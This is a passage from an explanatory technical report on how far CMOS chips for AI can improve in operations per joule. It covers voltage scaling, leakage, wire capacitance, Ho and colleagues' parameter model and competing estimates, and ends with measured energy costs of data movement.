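| 150 mV | 0.56 | 1.27 | 1.83 | 2.7 |
| 100 mV | 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.28 | 6.5 |

Near the minimum-energy point, speed depends much more strongly on voltage than energy does. Raising the supply voltage from 200 to 300 mV uses 45% more energy but makes the chain more than eight times as fast, so a designer would rarely choose the exact minimum.

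Lowering the threshold doesn't move the minimum. The transistors leak more, but they also switch faster by the same factor, so they leak for a shorter time and the two effects cancel. The minimum does depend on how much of the circuit is idle. If only 10% of the inverters switch in each cycle, the same formula puts the minimum at about 0.32 V, because ten times as many transistors leak for each useful switching. Real processors have many idle parts. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the minimum for practical circuits at 300 to 500 mV, and estimates that lower voltages would save at most a factor of 3 to 10 compared with designs at around 1 V. Starting from today's 0.7 V, lowering the voltage to that range would cut switching energy by a factor of only 2 to 5.

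Zhai and colleagues also recorded how much speed ordinary programs needed on two variable-voltage processors. They concluded that most processors would benefit from running below half their normal voltage, but that running below the threshold voltage would help only those that are nearly idle most of the time. An AI accelerator in a data centre is the opposite case, since its owner wants it to work all day.

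### Why half a volt may be the practical floor

Suman Datta and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2022 that logic needs about 0.5 V in practice. As Ho and colleagues summarise the argument, a chip needs 0.2 V to keep leakage acceptably low and another 0.3 V to deliver enough current.

The 0.2 V part follows from the subthreshold swing. At an ideal 60 mV per decade, 0.2 V reduces the current by a factor of about 2,000 between the threshold and the off state, but at 90 mV per decade the factor is only 170. The 0.3 V part has a weaker basis, because how much current is enough depends on how fast the chip has to be. Half a volt is therefore an engineering judgement, and a designer who accepts a slower chip can go lower.

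**Speed and area.** Zhai and colleagues use the standard approximation that a gate's delay, at normal voltages, is proportional to V/(V − V_th)^1.3, where V_th is the threshold voltage. With a threshold of 0.2 V, lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.5 V makes a gate 1.4 times as slow and halves its switching energy. AI workloads are largely multiplications that can run in parallel, so a designer can make up for the lost speed with 40% more circuits.

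Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of chips. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and that running it at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. At those prices, halving the energy would save $1,500 per chip, while buying 40% more chips would add $12,000 for each original chip. However, the sale price includes a large profit, and Ho and colleagues note that electricity costs are becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing. A company that can't get more power for its site might also accept the extra cost.

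Gates slow down sharply as the supply voltage falls below the transistors' threshold voltage. With a 0.4 V threshold and a subthreshold swing of 90 mV per decade, a gate is roughly 80 times as slow at 0.2 V as at 0.4 V. Making up for the lost speed would take an enormous area of silicon, all of it leaking current.

**Variation between transistors.** Transistors on the same chip differ slightly. Cao and colleagues list differences in channel length and thickness, the insulator and the number of impurity atoms, all of which can change the threshold voltage. With a supply of 0.7 V and a threshold of about 0.3 V, a transistor whose threshold is 30 mV higher than its neighbour's carries about 10% less current. Below the threshold, where current changes tenfold for every 90 mV, it carries less than half as much. The clock period must be long enough for the slowest path, and the rest of the chip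 leaks until that path finishes. *Enabling Ultra-Low-Power Always-On Feedforward Leakage Suppression Logic Circuits with FDSOI* (2026) also notes that delays vary widely below the threshold, even though the minimum-energy voltage usually lies there. Designers raise the voltage to allow for this variation, which loses part of the expected energy saving.

**Cooling.** The swing is proportional to temperature, so cold transistors turn off more sharply. *Energy efficient computing at cryogenic temperatures* (2024) explores chips at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where the ideal swing is 15 mV per decade. In the 0.5 V budget, this would shrink the 0.2 V for leakage to 0.05 V, reducing the supply to 0.35 V and the switching energy by about half. But even a perfect refrigerator in a 300 K room needs 2.9 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at 77 K, so the total energy, including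 refrigeration, would nearly double. Cooling saves energy overall only if the other 0.3 V can also shrink, which is possible to some extent because electrons move more easily in cold silicon. If the whole supply voltage fell in proportion to temperature, switching energy would fall by a factor of 15, more than enough to offset the work of an ideal refrigerator.

### Leakage and FinFETs

In the early 2000s many engineers expected leakage to become the largest use of power in a processor. Falling thresholds were one cause of leakage. *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* (2007) describes another. In short transistors, the drain is so close to the source that its voltage lowers the barrier even when the transistor is off.

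According to Ho and colleagues, leakage power grew from about 0.01% of switching power in the 1-micrometre generation to about 10% in the 100-nanometre generation. In a 2013 study, switching still used most of the power, although industry projections had leakage overtaking it by the late 2000s.

One reason is that manufacturers stopped lowering the threshold, giving up the energy savings of a lower voltage to control leakage. They also redesigned the transistor. In 2007, Intel introduced a new insulator based on hafnium oxide. Electric fields act through it about five times as effectively as through silicon dioxide, so a layer five times as thick gives the gate the same control while letting far fewer electrons tunnel through.

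FinFETs followed in 2011. In earlier transistors, the channel was a flat region at the surface of the silicon, with the gate on top. Current could leak through the silicon deeper down, where the gate had little influence. A FinFET's channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides, so no part of the channel is far from the gate.

Cao and colleagues describe the effect with a "natural length", roughly the distance over which the source and drain disturb the channel. It is proportional to the square root of the product of the channel's thickness and the insulator's thickness, and it shrinks as the gate covers more sides. The channel must be at least three to five natural lengths long for the gate to keep control. A thin fin with a gate on three sides can therefore have a shorter channel without leaking. But performance drops quickly in fins thinner than about 4 nanometres. The newest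 transistors instead wrap the gate all the way around thin, stacked sheets, but Cao and colleagues expect the sheets can't be thinner than about 3 nanometres.

Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors would leak only 0.01 W at the rate reported for one FinFET, compared with 520 W for an older type of device. That FinFET was designed for ultra-low-power uses, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement in real products. Transistors in a fast processor have lower threshold voltages and leak more. Still, the calculation shows that leakage can be very small when a designer prioritizes reducing it.

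FinFETs bring the swing closer to 60 mV per decade but cannot take it below that. Leakage now matters less for the power it uses directly than for limiting how far the supply voltage can be lowered across the chip, including in the wires. Ho and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model, which ignores leakage provided the supply voltage stays high enough.

### Wires

A wire is a capacitor too, because only a thin layer of insulator separates it from nearby wires. Ho and colleagues put the capacitance of a typical on-chip wire at about 2 picofarads (10⁻¹² farads) per centimetre. This figure hardly changed in the industry's roadmaps between 2007 and 2022, and the 2022 edition projected no decrease over the following 15 years.

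The energy per bit follows directly. One millimetre of wire has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads. At 0.7 V, a full charge and discharge loses

CV² = 0.2 × 10⁻¹² × 0.7² ≈ 0.1 × 10⁻¹² J

or 0.1 picojoules (pJ). This is the cost when the wire goes up and down again for one bit. With random data, a wire goes from 0 to 1 in only a quarter of clock cycles, so the average is about 0.025 pJ per bit per millimetre. Sending a 16-bit number over one millimetre then takes 0.4 pJ. Ho and colleagues put a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 pJ, so moving a number by a millimetre can take more than twice as much energy as doing arithmetic on it. An H100 is about 28 mm wide. A full charge and discharge of a wire across the whole chip would lose 2.8 pJ, without counting the repeaters that boost the signal.

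A wire only about 0.3 micrometres long has as much capacitance as a modern transistor, 64 attofarads. That length is about three times the average spacing between transistors on an H100. *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016) suggests that the energy used by logic may level off at around 100 aJ per bit once local wires and leakage are included. At 0.7 V, a single transistor attached to 0.7 micrometres of wire loses that much.

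Capacitance per millimetre has stayed the same because it depends on proportions rather than size. Narrower wires have less surface facing their neighbours, but the neighbours have moved closer as well. If every dimension of the cross-section shrinks by half, the two effects cancel. Engineers have three main ways to change this, each with a drawback:

- **Better insulators.** Capacitance is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant, which is about 4 for silicon dioxide and 1 for empty space. Replacing silicon dioxide can therefore reduce capacitance by a factor of 4 at most, and chips already use materials with lower values. These "low-k" materials get much of their advantage from tiny pores, and many are too brittle to survive manufacturing.
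- **Thinner wires.** Halving a wire's width at least doubles its resistance. The capacitance falls by much less than half, because the electric field also spreads from the wire's sides and edges. If it falls by 20%, for example, the signal delay, which is proportional to resistance times capacitance, grows by 60%.
- **Wider spacing.** Moving wires apart reduces the capacitance between them but makes the chip larger. Signals then have to travel farther, so the energy per millimetre falls while the number of millimetres rises. Distance also takes time. Even light in a vacuum travels only 16 cm in one clock cycle of an H100, and signals in wires are slower.

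In their most optimistic case, Ho and colleagues still allow for a tenfold reduction in capacitance, well beyond what a better insulator alone could achieve. Optical links would avoid the problem because they don't require charging the full length of a wire. For ordinary wires, the more promising options are to shorten them, by placing memory and arithmetic closer together, or to lower the voltage.

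### Energy at different voltages

The supply voltage affects transistors and wires equally. The table shows the energy of a full charge and discharge at each voltage discussed above, assuming today's capacitances. It leaves out leakage, which would add about 60% at 0.2 V in the 50-inverter chain.

| Supply voltage | Basis | One transistor (64 aF) | 1 mm of wire (0.2 pF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | Present chips | 31 aJ | 98,000 aJ |
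| 0.5 V | Practical floor proposed by Datta and colleagues | 16 aJ | 50,000 aJ |
| 0.3 V | Low end of the minimum-energy range for practical circuits | 5.8 aJ | 18,000 aJ |
| 0.2 V | Minimum-energy point of the 50-inverter chain | 2.6 aJ | 8,000 aJ |
| 0.036 V | Ideal inverter | 0.08 aJ | 260 aJ |

At 36 mV the transistor would use about 20 kT per cycle, less than the 61 kT needed to limit errors to one a year. A chip with today's capacitances would therefore make errors constantly at that voltage, even if its gates had enough gain. At 0.2 V the transistor uses about 600 kT per cycle, and thermal noise is no longer a concern.

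Lowering the supply voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 V cuts the switching energy by a factor of 2, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2 V cuts it by a factor of 12 before leakage is counted. Any larger gain has to come from lower capacitance or from using fewer transistors and less wire for each operation. Circuit theory gives the energy per transistor switching and per millimetre of wire, but not how many switchings or millimetres an operation needs. These numbers depend on the precision of the arithmetic, the amount of control circuitry and the distance to memory, so any estimate of the highest FLOP/J that CMOS can reach has to make assumptions about them.

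## Parameter models: estimates of the most operations per joule CMOS can reach

A ceiling on FLOP/J requires more than the energy of one transistor and one millimetre of wire. It also requires the number of transistors that switch and the length of wire that charges in each operation. Ho and colleagues combined these quantities in a model that they intended to be accurate to an order of magnitude. They wrote the energy of one operation as

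E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

In the first term, Q_S is the heat released when one transistor switches, and N_T is the number of transistors that switch per operation. In the second, C_L is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average length of the wires that charge, N is the number of wires that charge per operation, and V is the supply voltage. The maximum FLOP/J is 1/E.

The model ignores the energy needed to store bits, which is small, and short-circuit current, which would add at most 50%. It also ignores leakage. With the lowest leakage the team considered possible, 80 billion transistors would lose about 0.00001 W, which matters only if every other parameter is at its most optimistic value.

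### Which chips the model covers

An appendix to the paper defines a CMOS processor by five conditions:

- Its logic is digital, which excludes analogue computing.
- Electric charge represents the data, which excludes optical links and devices based on electron spin.
- Most operations are irreversible, so the chip loses the energy stored in its capacitors.
- Memory and logic are separate and exchange data over a bus, which excludes computing inside the memory.
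- It contains no engineered nanomaterials, such as carbon-nanotube wires.

The model covers chips with FinFETs, so its result is a limit for improved versions of today's chips. A chip with optical links could exceed that limit without contradicting the model.

### The ranges and their reasons

Ho and colleagues put the **energy per switch, Q_S,** at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J, or 7 to 240 kT. They started from the Landauer bound and raised it by one to two orders of magnitude for reliability, in line with three earlier analyses. The low end is too low for ordinary logic, because at 7 kT a transistor would make a thermal error about once in 1,400 switchings. At the middle of the range, 42 kT, a chip making 10¹⁹ switchings a second would make about seven errors a second, which some AI workloads might tolerate.

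The estimate for **switches per operation, N_T,** ranges from 30 to 3,000. A published design for a 4-bit whole-number multiplier has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, or 368 transistors. The team rounded this down to 300 because designing the circuit as a whole can save some transistors. If 10% of them switch in each operation, N_T is 30. The high end assumes ten times as many transistors, to include control logic and other overhead, with nearly all of them switching.

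The team checked the tenfold overhead against the H100. Multiplying the chip's 80 billion transistors by its 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, then dividing by its 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, gives 148,000 transistors per operation. The team guessed that at least a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic. A third is about 49,000, roughly ten times the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier might need.

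The assumed **wire capacitance, C_L,** ranges from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. The high end is today's value, and the low end would be a tenfold improvement.

**Wire length, L: 12.5 to 190 nanometres (nm).** From the H100's power, Ho and colleagues inferred about 240 nm of wire per switching transistor, five times the 48 nm spacing between transistor gates (the gate pitch) in the most advanced manufacturing process of the time. They assumed that this ratio will hold. The industry's 2022 roadmap expects a pitch of 38 nm by 2037, which gives the high end of 190 nm. For the low end, they used a pitch of 2.5 nm, which gives 12.5 nm. This pitch is the width of a hypothetical transistor whose gate is only as long as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, about 0.5 nm.

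**Wires per operation, N: 30 to 3,000.** Each switching transistor charges at least one wire, so this range is the same as for N_T.

**Supply voltage (V)** ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 V. The high end comes from the roadmap. The team chose the low end to include the minimum-energy point of about 0.2 V but exclude 36 mV, the lowest voltage at which an ideal inverter works.

### From ranges to a result

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each parameter and calculating the resulting energy. They used log-uniform distributions, so N_T is as likely to fall between 30 and 300 as between 300 and 3,000.

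Some parameters probably depend on one another. For example, spacing wires farther apart lowers C_L but raises L. Ho and colleagues did not know the strength or direction of the correlations between C_L, L and V, so they randomised both. They set the strength to ρ = |2X − 1|, where X follows a Beta(2,2) distribution, which makes ρ 0.375 on average. They then correlated the parameters using a Gaussian copula, a standard method for linking random variables, and reversed the direction with a probability of one half. They call this approach crude, but argue that treating every parameter as independent would make the estimate overconfident.

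The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J at 4-bit precision, or 0.21 fJ per operation. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way.

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so comparing it with the 4-bit limit requires converting that limit to 16-bit operations. Ho and colleagues assume that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which makes the limit 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16/J, or 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FP16/J. They conclude there is a 50% chance that progress will stop before efficiency improves roughly 200-fold.

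In a summary for Epoch AI, the research institute where the work began, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency can still improve 50- to 1,000-fold. This range spans about one standard deviation either way, so even if the model is right, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true limit falls outside it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses two standard deviations, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/J. Converted from 4-bit to 16-bit operations, that range would allow a 7-fold to 4,500-fold improvement on the H100. *GATE* uses the 4-bit figure without converting it, although AI developers have mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers.

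### Reworking the estimate by hand

The middle of a log-uniform range is the square root of its low end times its high end. The middle values are Q_S = 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, N_T = N = 300, C_L = 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m, L = 49 nm and V = 0.245 V. The two terms are then:

- Transistors: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ J
- Wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 49 × 10⁻⁹ × 300 × 0.245² = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J

The total is 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ J, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, about twice the simulated mean.

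The simulated mean is lower because the model adds two uncertain energies, and the sum depends mostly on whichever is larger. Suppose that the two energies have the same middle value, and that each is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than it. The total is ten times higher when both are high and ten times lower when both are low, so these cases balance. When one is high and the other low, the total is about five times higher, which raises the geometric mean of the four cases to 2.2 times the middle value. In the simulation, this effect is smaller if N and N_T vary together. Assuming the other parameters are independent, a rough calculation gives a mean of about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J in that case and 5 × 10¹⁵ otherwise.

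The next table changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Parameter | FLOP/J at its most favourable value | FLOP/J at its least favourable value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and wires per operation (N_T and N together) | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ | 100 |
| Supply voltage, V | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
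| Wire length, L | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4 |
| Wire capacitance, C_L | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3 |

The number of switches matters most because it multiplies both terms. It also depends the least on physics and the most on how simple designers are willing to make the circuit. Improving any other parameter helps by less than a factor of two, because each one affects only one of the terms.

The paper contains several errors. The most favourable wire parameters multiply to 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, but the paper's table lists 1.3 × 10¹⁸. The least favourable multiply to 2.4 × 10¹³, but the table lists 1.5 × 10¹³. The wire-length calculation uses 8 × 10¹¹ transistors for the H100 instead of 8 × 10¹⁰, though its result is consistent only with the correct number. It also uses V where it should use V², which makes no difference at the assumed 1 V. At 0.7 V, the length would be 490 nm if all the H100's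 power went into wires, and about 240 nm again if only half did. None of these errors should affect the main result, because the simulation draws from the parameter ranges rather than from the totals in the table.

### Where the improvement would come from

The same quantities roughly reproduce the energy use of a current chip. The H100 has 148,000 transistors per 16-bit operation. If 10% of them switch, each operation takes 14,800 switches. A modern transistor has a capacitance of 64 aF, and 240 nm of today's wire adds 48 aF. At 0.7 V, each switch uses 55 aJ and the operation uses 0.8 pJ, compared with the H100's actual 0.7 pJ.

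| | H100 | Middle of the model, at 16 bits | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation | 14,800 | 4,800 | 3-fold |
| Capacitance per switch, transistor and wire | 112 aF | 6 aF | 19-fold |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 V² | 0.06 V² | 8-fold |

Most of the projected improvement therefore comes from lower capacitance. The paper does not state this for the transistor because it derives Q_S from thermal reliability rather than from CV². At 0.245 V, the middle value of Q_S corresponds to a capacitance of 2.9 aF, about a twentieth of today's. Such a transistor would switch with about four electrons on its gate, compared with about 280 now.

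Silicon transistors probably cannot shrink that far, because fins can only get so thin and channels so short. If transistor capacitance stayed at 64 aF and every other parameter took its middle value, the limit would be 8 × 10¹⁴ FP4/J. If the wires also stayed as they are and the voltage fell only to 0.5 V, the limit would be 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FP4/J, about one fortieth of the published estimate. Converted to 16-bit operations, that is only five times the efficiency of the H100.

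### Memory traffic

Ho and colleagues based the wire length on wires inside the arithmetic unit. They acknowledge that real chips also use longer wires to reach memory, and say they chose the shorter length to get an upper bound. But their definition of CMOS requires memory and logic to be separate, so any chip that meets it must also use the longer wires.

Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ FLOP and moves at least 3n² numbers, so each number moved supports up to 2n/3 operations. Mamaluy and colleagues list a width of 12,288 for the matrices in GPT-3, which gives 8,192 operations per number. Fetching a 4-bit number from DRAM at today's 5 pJ per bit takes 20 pJ, or 2.4 fJ per operation. That is more than ten times the model's total of 0.21 fJ per operation, even if each number is fetched only once. DRAM could become more efficient, but most of its energy goes into long wires,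 whose capacitance per millimetre has hardly changed.

Memory access can use most of the energy in a computation even when the data is already on the chip. *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) reports that a multiply-accumulate operation (one multiplication and one addition) took only 75 fJ at 16 bits in a 28-nanometre process, and could take less than 10 fJ in newer processes with fewer bits. But each operation typically also needs two reads and one write in a small nearby buffer, which made it hard for digital designs to get below 150 to 200 fJ at 8 bits.

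This overhead depends on the chip's design. Murmann also describes chips for neural networks with 1-bit numbers that used about 4 fJ per multiply-accumulate, including memory, because the model's weights stayed in place. Some were partly analogue, which the definition of CMOS excludes, but fully digital versions with a similar layout were nearly as efficient.

Leaving out memory also distorts the comparison with the H100. The 700 W rating covers the whole GPU, including its memory, while the limit covers mainly arithmetic. Ho and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation now takes about 150 fJ. Their 16-bit limit is 3.4 fJ, so the gap for arithmetic is about 44-fold rather than 207-fold. For the whole GPU to improve 207-fold, data movement would have to improve by even more, and the model does not cover those savings.

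### Precision

Squaring the number of bits is a fair rule for a multiplier. The standard design needs 64 gates at 4 bits and about 1,400 at 16 bits, a ratio of 22 compared with the model's 16. The rule works less well for a whole operation, because AI chips multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results, and the running total needs more bits than the inputs. The sum of 1,000 products of 4-bit whole numbers can take 18 bits. An 18-bit adder has about 90 gates, more than the 4-bit multiplier, and it does not shrink with the square of the number of input bits. Data movement shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits.

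On real chips, the speedup from halving precision varies. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Repeating the comparison at 8 bits would therefore give about 400-fold room for improvement instead of 207-fold, with the same chip and the same model. A multiple of "current efficiency" is meaningful only if the precision is stated.

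### Low voltage at useful speed

The model does not account for speed. Its middle voltage of 0.245 V is close to the minimum-energy point of a simple chain of 50 inverters, where gates switch slowly. At 0.1 V, the bottom of the model's range, leakage in that chain used eight times as much energy as switching. The model ignores this leakage, so it overstates the savings for such a circuit at 0.1 V. An advanced low-leakage transistor would lose less energy, but it would switch even more slowly.

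Frank and Edwards calculated that choosing a conventional chip's voltage for efficiency could reduce the energy per switching event 25-fold from its value at the end of the industry roadmap. This result assumes a power of 0.01 W per chip and a voltage of roughly half the threshold voltage, so using the 700 W of one H100 this way would take 70,000 chips. They also warn that the energy in each transistor's channel would be so low that thermal noise might disrupt it.

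Raising V from 0.245 V to 0.5 V, with the other parameters at their middle values, lowers the limit by a factor of less than three, to 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FP4/J. However, this calculation keeps Q_S fixed, so it assumes that the transistor's capacitance shrinks even more to offset the higher voltage.

### Earlier and rival estimates

Michael Frank's *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005) made a similar estimate by counting electrons. He reasoned that a reliable signal needs about 1 electronvolt (eV), or 40 kT, and that every electron in the signal needs a barrier of that height to keep it from leaking away. The smallest circuits of the time used about 10,000 electrons per signal, or roughly 1 fJ. Allowing 100,000 logic operations for one 64-bit FLOP, he got a ceiling of 10¹⁰ FLOP/J for 2005 technology. Using 100 electrons per signal would raise the ceiling to 10¹² FLOP/J, and he doubted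 that ordinary transistors could work with many fewer. A single electron per signal would raise it to 10¹⁴ FLOP/J, but an ordinary transistor probably couldn't work with so few.

Later hardware fits this estimate fairly well. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, achieved 5.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/J at 64 bits in 2022, which is five times the ceiling for 2005 technology and about a twentieth of the ceiling for 100 electrons. Frank expected the industry to reach the 100-electron ceiling by 2015 if progress continued at its historical rate. The central estimate of the model by Ho and colleagues, with about four electrons per gate, is far beyond what he thought an ordinary transistor could do.

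His requirement of 1 eV for every electron is probably too strict. Present chips run at 0.7 V, so their electrons face a barrier lower than 1 eV. Some electrons leak away, but a CMOS gate replaces the lost charge by keeping its output connected to the supply or to ground. Frank (2006), in *The Reversible Computing Question*, estimated that leakage would keep fast transistors from using less than about 5 aJ per logic operation, which is 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule. With 64 gates per 4-bit multiplication, this is 3 × 10¹⁵ multiplications per joule. That figure is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, although it leaves out long wires and control logic.

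Chips could also accept some errors and correct them. Frank argued in 2005 that error correction saves no energy, since protecting a bit with a code takes at least as much energy as making the bit itself more robust. *Energy efficiency limits of logic and memory*, which Frank wrote with Agarwal, Cook and others in 2016, did find a benefit. It balanced the savings from smaller, less reliable logic against the growing energy needed for corrections, and found new correction methods with an energy limit about half that of existing ones, a difference well within the uncertainty of any of these models.

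**The overhead around a transistor.** Frank and Edwards concluded in 2023 that conventional CMOS could become only about 10 times more energy-efficient. Improvements on the industry roadmap were expected to give a factor of 2, and lowering the voltage to about 0.25 V might give another factor of 6. They estimated a practical limit of about 29 fJ per 8-bit operation, or 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. The model of Ho and colleagues gives more than 30 times as many operations per joule at the same precision.

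The two estimates differ mainly in where they apply the thermal limit. Frank and Edwards apply it to a single channel, the smallest part of a transistor that switches. A transistor has one to four channels, and the simplest logic gate has two transistors. Larger transistors, wires, other unwanted capacitance and the need to drive further gates multiply the energy by another 30 to 40. Frank and Edwards assume this overhead will remain. Ho and colleagues apply the limit to a whole transistor and assume that the wires shrink with it. Existing circuits support the lower estimate better, and the higher one is closer to an upper bound.

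Frank and Edwards also consider only the devices, not the design of the whole computer. By their figures, supercomputers became about 40,000 times as energy-efficient between 1997 and 2022. Better devices and better architecture each contributed about half of the orders of magnitude. A 10-fold limit on gains from devices therefore doesn't rule out a larger total gain in FLOP per joule.

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, has argued that GPUs are already close to the end of CMOS scaling. He took 2 aJ as the lowest practical energy for a switch with its local wiring. He estimated that NVIDIA's RTX 4090 uses 5.4 aJ per transistor switch, less than three times that minimum, by dividing its 450 W by its 76 billion transistors and 2.2 GHz clock and assuming that half the transistors switch in each cycle.

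The answer depends heavily on the assumed activity factor. With a more typical factor of 10%, each switch uses 27 aJ and the gap is 13-fold. Another commenter, replying to Cannell, made the same calculation for an iPhone chip and got 0.45 aJ, well below the supposed minimum of 2 aJ. The commenter had to guess the chip's power and clock speed, but the result suggests that either the minimum or the 50% activity factor is wrong.

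*Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell's essay comparing brains with computers, makes a separate argument about wires. It treats a wire as a row of tiny elements, each of which must lose at least the Landauer energy to pass on a bit. Critics objected that a signal does not travel by electrons hopping from one element to the next, and that engineers can change the energy per millimetre by orders of magnitude. Cannell responded that his method correctly predicts the energy used by real cables. With elements 1 nm long, the method gives a minimum of about 3 fJ per millimetre. An ordinary on-chip wire would use less than this at a supply voltage below 0.12 V, which is impractical but physically possible, so the method describes typical wires rather than a fundamental limit.

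Cannell's figure for a whole operation is less pessimistic than his comparison of switches. He considered 1 fJ per 4-bit FLOP, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, achievable for the arithmetic, and expected moving data to use most of the energy. The 10¹⁵ FLOP/J figure is within one standard deviation of the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

**Estimates from 2026.** Two recent papers put digital CMOS much closer to its limit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives a floor of about 100 fJ per operation and cites Ho and colleagues for it. But Ho and colleagues' limit is 3.4 fJ at 16 bits and 0.21 fJ at 4 bits. Their paper mentions 100 fJ as the energy that some present-day gates use to switch, not as a limit for a whole operation. The other source cited, a 2019 article by Marinella and Agarwal, is the basis for a chart in *Energy Efficient Deep Neural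 Network Processing* (Marinella, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). That chart shows both an optimistic and a pessimistic limit for digital CMOS, under a label that ends in a question mark. Katti and colleagues' own table also lists a digital chip, Intel's Loihi 2, at 15 trillion operations per joule, or 67 fJ each, which is below their 100 fJ floor.

Mamaluy and colleagues argue that better digital switches alone cannot bring AI hardware down to 1–100 fJ per operation, because a digital multiply-accumulate involves thousands of switches and uses 100 to 5,000 fJ in logic alone. Those figures are for present circuits, and Murmann reports lower ones. 3,000 switches would use only 1.2 fJ at 0.4 aJ each, which Mamaluy and colleagues take as the minimum for reliable switching. Their conclusion holds if capacitance and voltage stay near today's values, but it does not follow from the thermal limit.

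The table converts the main estimates to 16-bit precision, assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Katti and colleagues do not state a precision, so the table gives their figure unchanged.

| Estimate | FP16/J | Multiple of the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Frank and Edwards, devices only | 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹³ | 2–12 |
| Katti and colleagues, 100 fJ | 1 × 10¹³ | 7 |
| Frank in 2005, 100 electrons per signal | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 11 |
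| Cannell, arithmetic only | 6 × 10¹³ | 45 |
| Ho and colleagues, geometric mean | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207 |
| Frank in 2005, one electron per signal | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1,100 |

Most of the lower estimates come from researchers who are developing alternatives to conventional CMOS and so have a reason to stress its limits. But these estimates also include more of the capacitance that real circuits have. An estimate of around 10-fold assumes that transistors and wires remain much as they are, while an estimate of 200-fold requires both to shrink well beyond what the industry has planned.

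## Measurements and specifications: where present AI chips spend energy and how far they are from the bound

Estimates of how much the energy efficiency of CMOS can still improve range from about 10-fold to 200-fold, mainly because of different assumptions about how much energy chips must use on wires and other overhead. Measurements show what share of a present chip's energy goes to wires and to other overhead. Manufacturers' specifications give the peak speed and power of the whole chip, which are needed to calculate its FLOP/J.

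### The energy of single steps

In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published a table of the energy used by each step of a computation on a 45-nanometre chip. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, discussed it in a lecture for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). Reading 32 bits from even a small on-chip memory took more energy than a 32-bit floating-point operation, and moving them a few millimetres took even more.

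The energy needed for arithmetic has since fallen sharply, while the energy needed to send data along wires has fallen less. Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, puts an addition at about 1 fJ per bit and moving data across a chip at about 100 fJ per bit per millimetre. An addition therefore takes as much energy as moving a number 10 micrometres. The table applies his figures to a 32-bit number, except for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of DRAM mounted beside a GPU.

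| Step | Energy per 32-bit number |
|---|---|
| Adding it to another number | 0.03 pJ |
| Moving it 1 mm on the chip | 3 pJ |
| Reading it from a nearby memory of a few kilobytes | 5 pJ |
| Reading it from a memory of some megabytes, spread over the chip | 50 pJ |
| Moving it 28 mm, the width of an H100 | 90 pJ |
| Reading it from HBM | 110–370 pJ |
| Reading it from ordinary low-power DRAM | 640 pJ |

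The HBM range reflects disagreement between sources. Ralph Wittig of AMD, in slides published by Stanford (2026), gives about 3.5 pJ per bit, while *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes 11.7 pJ per bit for the H100. The two figures may cover different parts of the path between the memory and the arithmetic unit.

Nearly all the energy of a memory read goes into moving bits. A large on-chip memory consists of many small banks. Dally attributes 5 pJ of the table's 50 pJ to reading the bank and 45 pJ to carrying the address to the bank and the data back. Operating the memory cell takes a negligible amount. Wittig estimates that moving data, mostly sideways across the memory chips, can likewise take as much as 90% of HBM's power.

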